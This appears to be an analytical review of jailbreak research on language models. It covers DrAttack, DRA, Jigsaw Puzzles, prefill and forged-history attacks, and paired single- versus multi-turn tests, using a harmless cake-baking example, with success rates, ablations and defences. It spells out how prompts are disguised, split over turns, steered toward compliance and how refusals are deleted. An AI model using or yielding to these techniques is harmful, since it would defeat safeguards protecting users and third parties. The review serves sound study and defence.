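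DrAttack's lead over older attacks has held up less well. The earlier version of the DrAttack paper reported that PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 84.6% for DrAttack. In the new tests, PAIR beat DrAttack on nine of the ten models in that table. This is probably partly because PAIR relies on a second language model to rewrite the request, and Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far more capable than the models available for that role in 2023. DrAttack uses its helper model mainly for grammar and synonyms, so a stronger one helps it less. The 4% figure also came from another paper, so it may have understated how well PAIR worked even then.

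The same tests include an attack that shows the target model examples of harmful questions with compliant answers, then asks the forbidden question without splitting it. Comparing the two attacks gives a rough check on how much DrAttack's demonstration contributes. DrAttack did better on seven of the ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, where its success rate was 56%, compared with 9% for the harmful examples. On Mistral Large 3, the harmful examples worked on 99% of requests, so an attacker doesn't need to split requests to that model. The two attacks differ in more than the splitting, but examples of compliance alone clearly don't explain DrAttack's results on every model.

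Newer re-tests are hard to find. Luo and Han's September 2026 comparison covers 19 attacks, 15 defences and models as recent as GPT-5.4-mini, but it does not include DrAttack.

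## Disguise and Reconstruction: the request rebuilt in the model's own answer

Li and colleagues designed DrAttack so that the target model would not have to state the forbidden request, because they expected it to refuse once the full request appeared. In *Making Them Ask and Answer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead lead the target to write out the request at the start of its own reply, where they argue that safety training protects the model less. They call this the Disguise and Reconstruction Attack (DRA).

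### From puzzle to answer

Suppose an attacker uses DRA to send the request "how to bake a cake" to the assistant that must not discuss baking cakes. A script spells out the request letter by letter, hiding each letter inside an unrelated word or phrase and marking it so that the target model can find it. The prompt also lists the words of the request with some letters cut off, so "bake" might become "ba". These clipped words help weaker models reconstruct the request.

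The prompt then has the target begin its reply with a sentence that contains the solution, such as one announcing a plan for baking a cake. It also tells the target to open by agreeing eagerly and giving the first steps of an answer, and it discourages warnings. Liu and colleagues call this last part context manipulation; a shorter name is "steering". It serves the same purpose as the string of characters in Zou and colleagues' attack.

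If the attempt fails, the script changes how much it clips and tries again. After a refusal, it cuts more from the sensitive words. If the target answers but has reconstructed the wrong request, the script cuts less from the harmless words. It checks whether the reconstruction matches the original request by counting shared words and comparing embeddings. The script uses trial and error to manage Reza and colleagues' trade-off between hiding a request and keeping it recoverable.

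### The argument about training data

Special markers in a chat model's input separate the user's message from the model's reply. Developers teach refusal largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations. The harmful request in these examples is nearly always in the user's message, and the reply declines it. Replies that contain a harmful request and then decline it are rare, since developers train models not to write such requests. Liu and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to refuse harmful text from the user but gets little practice at refusing the same text in its own reply. Because the model learns from the markers to treat the two parts differently, its training to refuse the user's text doesn't fully carry over to its own.

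They state the claim as a pair of inequalities. Let *x* be a conversation with the harmful text in the user's message, and *x′* the same conversation with that text in the model's reply. Then

P(refusal | *x*) > P(refusal | *x′*)

P(cooperation | *x*) < P(cooperation | *x′*)

Liu and colleagues did not have access to the developers' training data, so they could only test whether models behave as the argument predicts. Models could also behave this way because they learn from ordinary text, before any safety training, that a writer who has begun to answer a question usually goes on answering it.

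### Moving the text from the question to the answer

Three of their measurements used Llama 2 13B Chat, whose internal workings can be inspected. In the attention measurement, the model gave more weight to a harmful request in its reply than in the user's message. When a refusal followed a bare request, the request's share of attention rose from 2.9% in the user's message to 10.8% in the reply. But the share also rose when a cooperative answer followed, from 4.3% to 10.6%, so greater attention does not explain why the model would cooperate. Text in the reply is also closer to the words that come next, which could raise its share regardless of its content.

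Liu and colleagues next measured perplexity, which for most of the harmful requests was higher in the reply than in the user's message, as the argument predicts. However, nearly all of the requests were phrased as questions, and a model seldom opens an answer with a question of any kind. They do not report a comparison with harmless questions, which would show whether harmfulness affected the result.

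They then measured how the request's position changed the model's likelihood of giving a fixed refusal or a fixed cooperative answer. Placing the bare request in the reply made the refusal less likely in every case, but made the cooperative answer more likely in only about half. Adding a few words of agreement before the request made both effects more consistent. This is the most direct evidence for the bias, and it suggests that moving the request weakens refusal without reliably producing an answer.

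A larger experiment tested whether position affects actual attacks. DRA tries to get the target to open its reply by agreeing, stating the request and giving the first steps. Liu and colleagues added this opening after the DRA prompt, either at the start of the model's reply or at the end of the user's message. The table gives success rates on 120 harmful questions for five open models.

| Condition | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Mistral | Zephyr | Mixtral |
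|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 15.8% | 0% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| DRA prompt alone | 100% | 69.2% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| Opening added to the reply | 100% | 75.8% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Opening added to the user's message | 90.8% | 9.2% | 56.7% | 71.6% | 64.1% |

The same text was more effective in the reply on every model, and on Llama 2 the difference was 67 points. But the experiment moved a whole compliant opening, including the agreement and the first steps, not just the request. That opening gives the model an answer to continue when it is in the reply, but undoes the disguise when it is in the user's message, because it states the request plainly. Exposing the request could account for the whole drop on Llama 2, since DRA never succeeded on that model when Liu and colleagues left the request undisguised. A cleaner experiment would move only the request.

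### The 91.1% on GPT-4

The questions came mostly from public collections, with about a fifth written by experts, and covered topics from cybercrime to copyright violations. An attempt succeeded only if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, repeated more than half of the question's words, and was flagged by a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. The script could retry after a failure, so the success rates are per question, not per attempt. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

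| Target | Direct request | DRA | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 15.8% | 100% | 2.30 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0% | 69.2% | 4.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the API | 0.8% | 93.3% | 2.44 |
| GPT-4, through the API | 0% | 89.2% | 2.38 |
| GPT-4, through the website | 0% | 91.1% | 3.80 |

The abstract gives the 91.1% from the website, which Liu and colleagues obtained by carrying out the script's steps by hand and tallying the replies themselves. That figure doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 120, since 109 would give 90.8% and 110 would give 91.7%. They may have used a different number of questions or made an arithmetic error. The 89.2% is the safer figure because it matches 107 successes out of 120 and comes from a named June 2023 release of GPT-4.

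With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were the same for Vicuna and the GPT-4 website and slightly lower elsewhere, including 86.7% for GPT-4 through the API, so the high rates don't depend on one classifier. DRA's lead over its rivals is less secure, because the check for repeated words favours DRA, which makes the target restate the question. A full answer that used different words could fail that check. PAIR still succeeded on 63.3% of the questions on GPT-4, with an average of about 20 queries. The earlier version of the DrAttack paper reported only 4% for PAIR.

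Llama 2's lower rate was due in large part to its default system prompt, which at the time included a long warning against harmful content. When a one-sentence prompt replaced it, DRA succeeded on 94.2% of the questions. Meta later stopped using the long prompt by default because it made the model refuse harmless requests.

### What the disguise and the rebuilding contribute

Liu and colleagues also removed one part of the attack at a time. To remove the disguise, they gave the request in plain words. To remove the rebuilding, they had the target begin its answer with a vague phrase instead of the request. To remove the steering, they cut the pressure to comply and had the target begin with a neutral heading that still contained the request.

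| Version | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Mistral | Zephyr | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 69.2% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| No disguise | 82.5% | 0% | 81.7% | 84.1% | 24.2% |
| No rebuilding | 52.2% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| No steering | 30.8% | 5.8% | 17.5% | 85.0% | 28.3% |

The losses can't be added up as shares of the total because the parts depend on one another. On Llama 2, removing any one part nearly ended the attack. The disguise was essential on Llama 2 and Mixtral, but removing it lowered the attack's success rate on the other three models by less than 20 points. Those three would mostly answer a plainly stated request if the prompt got them to begin their answer the right way.

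Removing the rebuilding step lowered the attack's success rate by 25 to 60 points, but Liu and colleagues report that these failures were often misunderstandings, not refusals. Writing out the solution seems to help the target keep track of what it is answering. Some of the benefit of rebuilding therefore comes from better comprehension, so the whole drop can't be counted as support for a bias in how the model guards its own reply.

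Removing the steering reduced the attack's success more than removing either other part on Vicuna and Mistral, and it led to outright refusals on every model except Zephyr. Without the steering, the prompt still asked the target to write the request at the start of its reply, yet Llama 2 answered only 5.8% of the questions. This counts against the idea that getting the request into the reply is enough. It doesn't refute the bias, since Llama 2 may have refused before writing the request, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Zephyr's developers fine-tuned it from Mistral with less safety data, which may explain its 85.0%.

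Instructions about the form of an answer can suppress refusal even when the request isn't disguised. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B on 154 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that the model usually refused. Telling the model to reply with a single letter cut an estimate of its refusal probability from about 0.5 to 0.05. The effect may be smaller for long answers, because a one-letter reply leaves no room for an apology, but the result supports the view that steering accounts for much of DRA's success.

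Liu and colleagues also tested the attack with several other disguises in place of the letter puzzle, keeping the remaining parts. On GPT-3.5, translating the request into Swahili succeeded for 80.8% of the questions, compared with 93.3% for the puzzle. On Llama 2, which misread most of the translations, it succeeded for only 11.7%. Simple ciphers did badly on both models. GPT-3.5 usually failed to decode them, while Llama 2 refused 85.5% of the requests in one of the ciphers. The puzzle has an advantage over these disguises because both models could solve it.

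DRA also got past defences that focus on the prompt. Each of the three defences that Li and colleagues had used against DrAttack let through at least 82 of the 83 prompts that had worked on Llama 2. Bergeron, in which a second model checks both the prompt and the reply, stopped all 83. Liu and colleagues credit the check on the reply, where the target model has stated the request and answered it in plain language. They consider Bergeron impractical because it took about 43 seconds per prompt.

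### Evidence from newer models

The closest later support comes from prefilling, in which an attacker who controls how a model runs writes the first words of its reply. Liu and colleagues did this when they added the opening to the reply. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) finds that prefilling still reliably draws harmful answers from a wide range of recent open models, so the weakness has outlasted the models of 2023. But a prefilled opening usually signals compliance as well as placing text in the reply, so this evidence has the same ambiguity as the original experiment.

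Published repeats of the position experiment on newer models are hard to find. Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect in GPT-4o, which refused more when it wrote out the request. *Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025), which describes an attack that forges the model's earlier messages, proposes that safety training teaches models to scrutinise the user's text but implicitly trust text attributed to themselves. This is very close to Liu and colleagues' argument, but the paper offers it as a hypothesis to explain why the attack works.

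Other work attributes the weakness to where refusals occur in a reply, not to who appears to have written the harmful text. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that refusals in training data almost always come within the first few words, so models learn little about refusing later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that full-length refusals don't solve this, because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once the reply has begun with an apology, and training on it changes the model very little. On either account, an agreeable opening would get the model past the point where it normally refuses, even if the opening didn't mention the request.

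*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that the model can still recognise the harm at that stage. Partway through a harmful answer, inserting the marker that opens the model's turn restored refusal. This supports Liu and colleagues' emphasis on the markers, but it fits the rival explanation at least as well, because the marker also returns the model to the point where refusals normally begin.

The full DRA attack still works on some newer models, but much less well on others. Geng, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, using GPT-4o as the judge and counting only replies that were both harmful and relevant. It succeeded on 98% of requests to DeepSeek-V3.2 and 82% to Qwen3-max, but on 20% to Gemini 3 and 2% to GPT-5. Direct requests succeeded at most 4% of the time on each model. GPT-5 may still have the bias despite its low rate, because it may have refused the puzzle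 without ever writing out the request.

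## Jigsaw Puzzles: fragments delivered over several turns

In Jigsaw Puzzles, an attack that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the attacker sends the fragments of a request one at a time over several turns and tells the target to answer the request without writing it out. DRA instead puts all the pieces in one message and has the target write out the reassembled request. Yang and colleagues also included a control that the DrAttack experiments lacked, in which the target gets the same instruction followed by the request in one piece.

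### The conversation

Suppose the attacker wants the assistant that must not discuss baking cakes to answer "How do I bake a cake?" In the first message, which contains no part of the question, the attacker says that a question will arrive in a certain number of pieces, one per message, and that the assistant should join them and answer when it receives a cue. The attacker also tells the assistant not to state the joined question, to open with a disclaimer that calls the answer hypothetical, and then to give a set number of detailed steps.

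A script prepares the fragments with GPT-4's help. It first rewrites every question to begin the same way, so that differences in phrasing don't affect the results. GPT-4 then picks out the sensitive words, here "bake" and "cake", and cuts each into two parts of at least two letters. The assistant would receive "How do I", "ba", "ke", "a", "ca" and "ke" in six separate messages, acknowledge each one, and answer after the cue. The script always puts the opening words in their own message, because some models otherwise began to answer before they had all the pieces.

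Most multi-turn attacks work by gradual persuasion. In Crescendo, a well-known example, the attacker starts with innocent questions and steers towards the forbidden topic. As *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes it, a second language model writes each new message in response to the conversation so far, and tries again if the target refuses. Such an attack therefore depends partly on how persuasive the second model's messages are. Jigsaw Puzzles doesn't, because a script fixes all its messages in advance. *Structured Multi-step Jailbreaking under a Hamiltonian Generative Formulation* also compares its method to a jigsaw, but its pieces are complete, harmless-looking questions that the target can answer separately, rather than fragments like "ke" that contain no request.

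### The headline figure

Yang and colleagues took their questions from a collection of 500 by Gong and colleagues, who also devised the 2023 attack that prints fragments in images. They removed the requests for legal, medical and financial advice, then manually removed repetitive or unrealistic questions, which left 189. They asked each of five models every question five times and ran the whole experiment three times, for 2,835 attempts per model.

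The average success rate of 93.76% reported in the abstract is per question, and the average per attempt is about 77%. Direct requests, given the same number of attempts, succeeded in about 4% of them on average, so the attack was highly effective by either measure. But the per-question rate doesn't show large differences between models. On Gemini-1.5-Pro, the attack succeeded on 84.83% of questions but in only 52.70% of attempts.

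Some of the questions may not be very harmful. The examples Yang and colleagues print from the collection include how to create a fake online identity and how to produce adult content commercially, which is legal in many countries. Still, all the models except Llama-3.1-70B refused almost all the questions when asked directly.

The researchers checked their judge, Llama Guard 3, on 500 replies, counting a reply as harmful only if a human annotator and a GPT-4 judge both gave it at least 3 out of 5. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 overall, but only 0.55 on replies from GPT-4o-mini. That model sometimes joined the pieces wrongly and responded to only part of the question, and Llama Guard tended to flag such replies as harmful, so the attack's success rates on GPT-4o-mini are probably too high.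 Kappa was also fairly low for GPT-4, at 0.63, but this is less worrying because nearly all of GPT-4's replies were harmful, and kappa tends to fall when one category dominates.

### What the splitting adds

To isolate the effect of splitting, Yang and colleagues sent the target the usual opening instruction, then the complete question in the next message. The table gives per-attempt success rates, and the last column is the difference between the previous two, in percentage points.

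| Target | Direct request | Instruction, then whole question | Instruction, then fragments | Added by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.04% | 37.81% | 52.70% | 14.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.59% | 27.73% | 86.88% | 59.15 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85% | 91.64% | 93.65% | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60% | 6.56% | 66.81% | 60.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.95% | 61.62% | 86.63% | 25.01 |

On GPT-4, splitting the question adds almost nothing to the attack's success. The instruction alone raised the success rate from under 1% to 91.64%, even with the question left whole. Jigsaw Puzzles is in effect an ordinary jailbreak on this model, and it works because the instruction dictates the form of the reply.

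On GPT-4o, by contrast, the same instruction added only 3 points when the question was whole, and splitting the question added another 60. The instruction alone also had fairly little effect on Llama-3.1-70B, while splitting was effective. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Pro fall in between, though on both the instruction added more than the splitting did.

Averaged over the five models, the success rate rose by 73 percentage points, with 41 coming from the instruction and 32 from the splitting. But this average does not closely match any single model's results, and testing GPT-4 alone would have led to the opposite conclusion about whether splitting matters from testing GPT-4o alone.

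On GPT-4o-mini, splitting the question raised the success rate by 25 points per attempt but by less than 5 points per question, because five tries with the whole question already succeeded on 91.01% of the questions. An attacker with time to retry would gain little from splitting the question on that model.

The control doesn't separate the form of the request from the length of the conversation, because a whole question takes one message and the fragments take several. The experiments on turns suggest that length matters a good deal for some of the models.

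### Where to cut

Yang and colleagues also tried leaving the sensitive words intact. For the cake, the assistant would receive "How do I", "bake", "a" and "cake". On GPT-4o, this raised the success rate from 6.56% to 54.74%, and cutting the words in two added another 12 points. On Llama-3.1-70B, the increases were 52 and 7 points. Most of the benefit of splitting therefore came from separating the sensitive words from the rest of the question. In many attempts, neither model refused when it saw those words whole, so neither was reacting mainly to the words themselves. However, Yang and colleagues report that the words triggered many of the remaining refusals.

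Splitting a request into smaller pieces makes it harder for the model to reassemble. When GPT-4o-mini received half-words rather than whole words, the attack's per-attempt success rate rose by about 2 points, but its per-question rate fell from 97.88% to 95.77%. When the attack failed, the model had often joined the pieces wrongly and given an irrelevant answer. Reza and colleagues describe this trade-off, and here the two effects nearly cancel out.

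Sending every word in a separate message also confused models, so more fragments do not necessarily make a stronger attack. The models lost track of the pieces or answered only some of them, and the success rate on Gemini-1.5-Pro dropped to 28.22%, lower than with the unsplit question.

In a last variation, the researchers cut each sensitive word where the target model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, would have cut it. The success rates were within about 3.5 points of the usual method on every model. But many common words are single tokens, and for those the researchers used their usual cuts, so the two methods must often have produced the same fragments. The similar success rates are therefore only weak evidence that the place of the cut is unimportant.

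### The disclaimer and the unwritten question

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the opening instruction in four combinations while still splitting the question. They report the changes in success rate, and subtracting those changes from the full attack's rate gives these per-attempt rates.

| Instruction | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
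| Full | 52.70% | 86.88% | 93.65% | 66.81% | 86.63% |
| Target may write out the question | 28.89% | 83.70% | 93.02% | 32.38% | 88.57% |
| No disclaimer | 16.93% | 62.86% | 73.54% | 66.77% | 76.19% |
| No disclaimer or fixed opening | 7.62% | 52.59% | 49.95% | 64.23% | 69.52% |
| No disclaimer or fixed opening, and target may write out the question | 1.80% | 43.92% | 20.85% | 49.95% | 57.99% |

The last row is close to a test of splitting without any pressure to comply, although the instruction still asked for five detailed steps. The results fit the earlier control well. Fragments with this bare instruction worked in half of the attempts on GPT-4o but only a fifth on GPT-4. On Gemini-1.5-Pro, they did hardly better than a direct request. With the full instruction, splitting raised the success rate on that model by almost 15 points, so there it seems to help only when the prompt also pressures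 the model to answer.

Yang and colleagues included the disclaimer to get past filters on the reply, but that can't be its only effect. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on their own hardware and describe it as relying mainly on its training, yet removing the disclaimer lowered the attack's score by 24 points. The disclaimer must have made the model itself more willing to answer. Liu and colleagues' steering has a similar effect in DRA. On GPT-4o, removing the disclaimer changed the score by only 0.04 points, so that model's refusals evidently depended on something else.

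The ban on writing out the question mattered most on GPT-4o. When the instruction allowed the model to write out the joined question, the attack's success rate fell from 66.81% to 32.38%. Yang and colleagues observed that the question then became part of the context and triggered a refusal, as Li and colleagues had predicted when they designed DrAttack. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded slightly more often without the ban, because writing out the question helped the model join the pieces correctly. The success rates on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4 barely changed. These models still had to begin with the disclaimer, so they tended not to write out the question even when allowed to. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how writing it out would have affected the attack.

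With the ban lifted, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 32.38% of attempts when the model had to begin with the disclaimer but in 49.95% when it did not. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this difference. Perhaps the disclaimer, which referred to the joined question, encouraged GPT-4o to state that question, but testing this would require counting how often the model did so in each condition.

These results conflict less than they seem to with those for DRA, which worked better when the target wrote out the request. Liu and colleagues compared a request in the reply with the same request in the user's message, whereas Jigsaw Puzzles compares a request in the reply with one that is never written out. GPT-4o could be most likely to refuse a request in the user's message, less likely to refuse one in its own reply, and least likely to refuse one that is never written out. Both sets of results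 would fit that order. Together, they show that having the target write out the request can help or harm an attack, depending on whether the target is more prone to refusal or to confusion.

### One message or several

Yang and colleagues next tested whether the attack needs a real conversation. In the single-turn version, the attacker puts the instruction and all the fragments in one message. The simulated version adds a made-up exchange in which the target acknowledges each fragment. The table compares both versions with the real conversation and repeats the results for the whole question. The last row shows results for a version in which the attacker also tampers with the conversation.

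| Condition | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question after the instruction | 37.81% | 27.73% | 91.64% | 6.56% | 61.62% |
| Fragments in one message | 35.06% | 87.87% | 90.48% | 10.86% | 38.48% |
| Fragments in a simulated conversation | 44.52% | 86.88% | 91.96% | 17.57% | 89.10% |
| Fragments in a real conversation | 52.70% | 86.88% | 93.65% | 66.81% | 86.63% |
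| Real conversation with early refusals replaced | 54.53% | 86.81% | 95.66% | 86.28% | 88.01% |

On GPT-4o, splitting the question within one message raised the success rate by only about 4 points compared with asking it whole, while sending the same fragments in separate turns raised it by 60 points. The gain on GPT-4o therefore came from combining splitting with separate turns, rather than from splitting alone. On Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate rose just as much, whether the fragments came in one message or in separate turns.

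Against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Pro, the attack did slightly or much worse with all the fragments in one message than with no splitting at all. Yang and colleagues attribute the general decline in the single-turn version to safeguards being more likely to react when the fragments arrive together. GPT-4o-mini may also have failed to join the fragments, since it had trouble joining pieces in other tests. They don't report how many of the single-turn failures were refusals.

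Real turns raised the average success rate from about 53% to 77%, but more than four-fifths of that increase came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An average across different attacks can be just as misleading. *APort Vault* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents that make payments, found that extra turns raised one technique's successes from 1 to 112, in roughly 2,200 attempts each, but hardly affected the others.

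The 49-point gap between the simulated and real conversations on GPT-4o is puzzling. If the researchers kept the usual markers between the user's messages and the model's in the simulated conversation, GPT-4o would have read nearly the same text in both cases, and the gap would be hard to explain. They describe the simulated version as a single-turn input, so they may have put the whole conversation inside one user message. In that case, the result would suggest that GPT-4o treats a marked series of turns differently from a written account of one. The paper does not describe the format clearly enough to tell which they used.

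### Replacing a refusal

GPT-4o sometimes refused as soon as it had the last fragment, before the attacker sent the cue. It had evidently reassembled the question and detected that it was harmful. Yang and colleagues then replaced the refusal with a short message, attributed to the model, that invited the cue. When they sent the cue, GPT-4o answered the question in many cases.

This raised the per-attempt success rate on GPT-4o from 66.81% to 86.28%, cutting failures by nearly three-fifths. Apart from random variation between the experiments, early refusals must have caused at least that share of the original failures. Much of GPT-4o's remaining resistance therefore depended on refusals that the attacker could delete and that the model often did not repeat.

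Jigsaw Puzzles states that fabricating the history slightly improved the attack on all the models. But outside GPT-4o, the success rate per attempt changed by 2 points or less, and on Llama-3.1-70B it fell by 0.07 points. Those models may seldom have refused early, which would leave the attacker few refusals to replace.

Replacing a reply takes more access than the rest of the attack. Developers who use a model through an API usually send the conversation history themselves and can change it, but users of an ordinary chat website can't edit the model's replies. The 66.81% figure is therefore more relevant to a chat product.

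Later attacks have used fabricated history without splitting the request. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting* (Du, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates, to find invented dialogue that draws a harmful answer. *GRAF* (2025) combines invented dialogue with prompts that it continually rewrites, and reports success against six models. Because neither method depends on fragments, the weakness that Yang and colleagues exploited in GPT-4o is not limited to split-prompt attacks.

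### A one-sentence defence

Yang and colleagues also compared Jigsaw Puzzles with other attacks on GPT-4 and tested two defences. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, allowed 15 attempts at each, and counted a request as successful if a GPT-4 judge gave at least one reply the maximum score of 5. Each defence was a single sentence in the system prompt. The first, which Zeng and colleagues wrote to counter their own persuasion attack, PAP, told the model that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. The second told the model that it still knew right from wrong when a question arrived in pieces.

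| Attack on GPT-4 | No defence | Warning about persuasion | Warning about split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Puzzles | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| PAP | 88% | 38% | not reported |
| PAIR | 54% | 14% | not reported |

Jigsaw Puzzles calls its 92% a state-of-the-art result, but its lead over PAP is two requests out of 50. PAIR's 54% also differs from the rates that the DrAttack and DRA papers each reported for it on GPT-4, so comparisons like these are weak evidence of which attack works best.

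The second warning reduced the number of successful requests from 46 to 38, and Yang and colleagues take the remaining 76% as evidence that their attack resists defences. That rate is a poor measure of resistance because it counts a request as successful if any of 15 attempts works. If every request had only a 10% chance of success per attempt, about 79% would still succeed at least once in 15 tries. The warning could therefore have stopped most individual attempts and still left a per-request rate similar to the one reported. Yang and colleagues give no per-attempt rate for this test, so we don't know how much the warning helps. The result does show that the warning won't stop an attacker who can retry freely.

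GPT-4 was also an odd choice of target for a warning about split questions. In the main experiment, the opening instruction accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on that model, and splitting added only 2 points, so the warning addressed the part of the attack that mattered least. It might have helped more with GPT-4o, which refused most of the questions when they were asked whole. For GPT-4, a warning about demands for disclaimers might have worked better. The researchers also did not measure whether either sentence made GPT-4 refuse harmless requests, which would be the main drawback of using it in a product.

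### Later attacks and newer models

Yang and colleagues published a revised paper at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025. Its abstract reports the same five models and the same 93.76%, and adds that the attack performed consistently on standard benchmarks and resisted defences on both the input and the output. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. No published tests of Jigsaw Puzzles on newer models are easy to find, so any judgement of how well it works now has to rest on evidence from related attacks.

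*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the most discouraging result for an attacker. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with h4rm3l, a tool that disguises requests in fixed ways without adapting to the target's replies, only 0.17% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Persuasion in a single message succeeded more often, at 3.00% and 0.42%. The h4rm3l results are relevant because Jigsaw Puzzles also uses a fixed script. But the study counted a reply as harmful only if four of five judges agreed, a stricter standard than a single pass by Llama Guard. It also did not test sending fragments over several turns, which was the decisive step on GPT-4o.

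Other results from 2025 suggest that disguising words still worked on some models. *PUZZLED* (2025) hides a request's keywords in word searches, anagrams and crosswords, and reports consistently high success rates on five models, including GPT-4.1. Its method is closer to DRA than to Jigsaw Puzzles because the target model has to work out the keywords from clues.

Reasoning models may also be harder to attack this way, because they write out their working before they reply, and an instruction not to state the question in the reply may not keep it out of the working. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, received a request about a dangerous chemical with the sensitive words broken up and misspelled. Without reasoning, the model treated the chemical's name as a typo and partly answered, but with reasoning it spelled out the name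 in its working and refused. GPT-4o's higher refusal rate when it wrote out the joined question fits this pattern, though the one Qwen example can't show how often reasoning has this effect.

The recent attack most similar to Jigsaw Puzzles is *Divide and Inject* (2026), which targets agents, or models that use tools such as web search. The attacker plants two fragments of an instruction in separate texts that the agent retrieves while doing a task for someone else. The attacker never talks to the model. The attacker also uses the first text to encourage the agent to retain and combine related information, and the last to cue it to put the fragments together. Jigsaw Puzzles uses a similar opening instruction and final cue.

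The attack succeeded in 40.7% of cases on average across the models, and in 47.6% when the texts contained twice as much irrelevant filler. So agents built on recent models can still reassemble an instruction that arrives in stages and act on it. As in Jigsaw Puzzles, however, the attack combined splitting with other techniques. The attacker repeated each fragment three times and used an automated search to tune the wording, and according to the paper, the result should not be attributed to the separation alone. The attack also makes an agent follow a stranger's instruction, and resisting that may depend on a different part of its training than refusing harmful questions does.

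## The same request in one turn or several

In the Jigsaw Puzzles study, GPT-4o complied far less often when the fragments arrived in one message than when the same fragments were sent over several turns, while Llama-3.1-70B complied equally often in both cases. To test whether layout alone can determine whether a model refuses a request, researchers must change the layout while keeping the meaning, wording and instructions the same, which few attack papers do.

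### Why most comparisons can't answer the question

*AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attack that succeeded 86% of the time over five turns but only 35% of the time in one. The attacking program rewrites its prompts after each reply, so the longer attack uses different words and gets more chances. The extra chances alone could explain the difference, because five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

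*MultiBreak* (2026) compares multi-turn conversations with single prompts that pursue the same harmful aims, but a separate tool wrote the single prompts and may have written weaker ones. According to *MT-JailBench*, most multi-turn attacks combine several components, so a higher success rate may reflect better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget.

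Comparing long and short conversations within one attack method doesn't show whether extra turns help the attacker. In the Crescendo attacks that *PsychoPass* (2026) analyses, every failure used all eight permitted turns, while the successes took 3.3 turns on average. Longer conversations look safer in such data only because the attack stops when it succeeds.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (*One-Shot is Enough*, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from *AutoAdv*. They merged the user's messages from human-written multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, and these prompts did better than the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. But they also added instructions about how to answer and dropped the model's earlier replies. One of their scores takes the best result from three single-prompt formats, so the merged version gets three tries and the conversation gets one.

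### Inputs equal in meaning but different in structure

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* proposes a stricter test. If the assistant that must not discuss baking cakes refuses the question in plain English, it should also refuse the same question in Welsh, spread over three messages, or printed in a picture. These inputs differ in structure but have the same meaning.

The paper defines this formally using a mapping *M*, which pairs each input in one set with an input in another set that has the same meaning and is equally harmful. A system is "*M*-link safe" if, whenever it responds safely to an input in the first set, it also responds safely to that input's partner. The pairs can come from a clearly specified transformation, such as translation, or from measured similarity between embeddings. Role play doesn't qualify because it adds to the meaning of the request.

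*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a model may refuse only certain formulations of a harmful request, so developers should report how consistently it refuses variants with the same meaning.

The formal definition is demanding because it requires a guarantee. Replies vary from one run to the next, so a model that refuses both versions 99% of the time does not meet it. The definition is also lenient, because it counts a harmless reply as safe even when the model has misread the request, so an assistant that knew no Welsh would pass the Welsh test perfectly.

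### A cipher in one turn and in several

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, was the first paired test of single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same request. It used a word-substitution cipher. In the cake example, the attacker would tell the assistant that "polish" stands for "bake" and "lantern" for "cake", then ask how to polish a lantern. The target must combine two fragments, the list of substitutions and the coded question. The prompt also dictates the first step of the answer, and half of the variants ask for the reply in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet.

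In the single-turn version, the attacker sends all of this in one message. In the multi-turn version, the attacker sends the same text in pieces, with each substitution in its own message and the coded question and remaining instructions in the last one. The user's words are almost identical in both versions. Requests without a cipher hardly ever worked in preliminary tests, so the experiment covers only disguised requests.

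Gibbs and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, three sizes of Claude 3 and two sizes of Llama 3. They labelled 382 pairs by hand and excluded ambiguous replies. On average, 21.0% of the single-turn attacks succeeded, compared with 24.1% of the multi-turn attacks.

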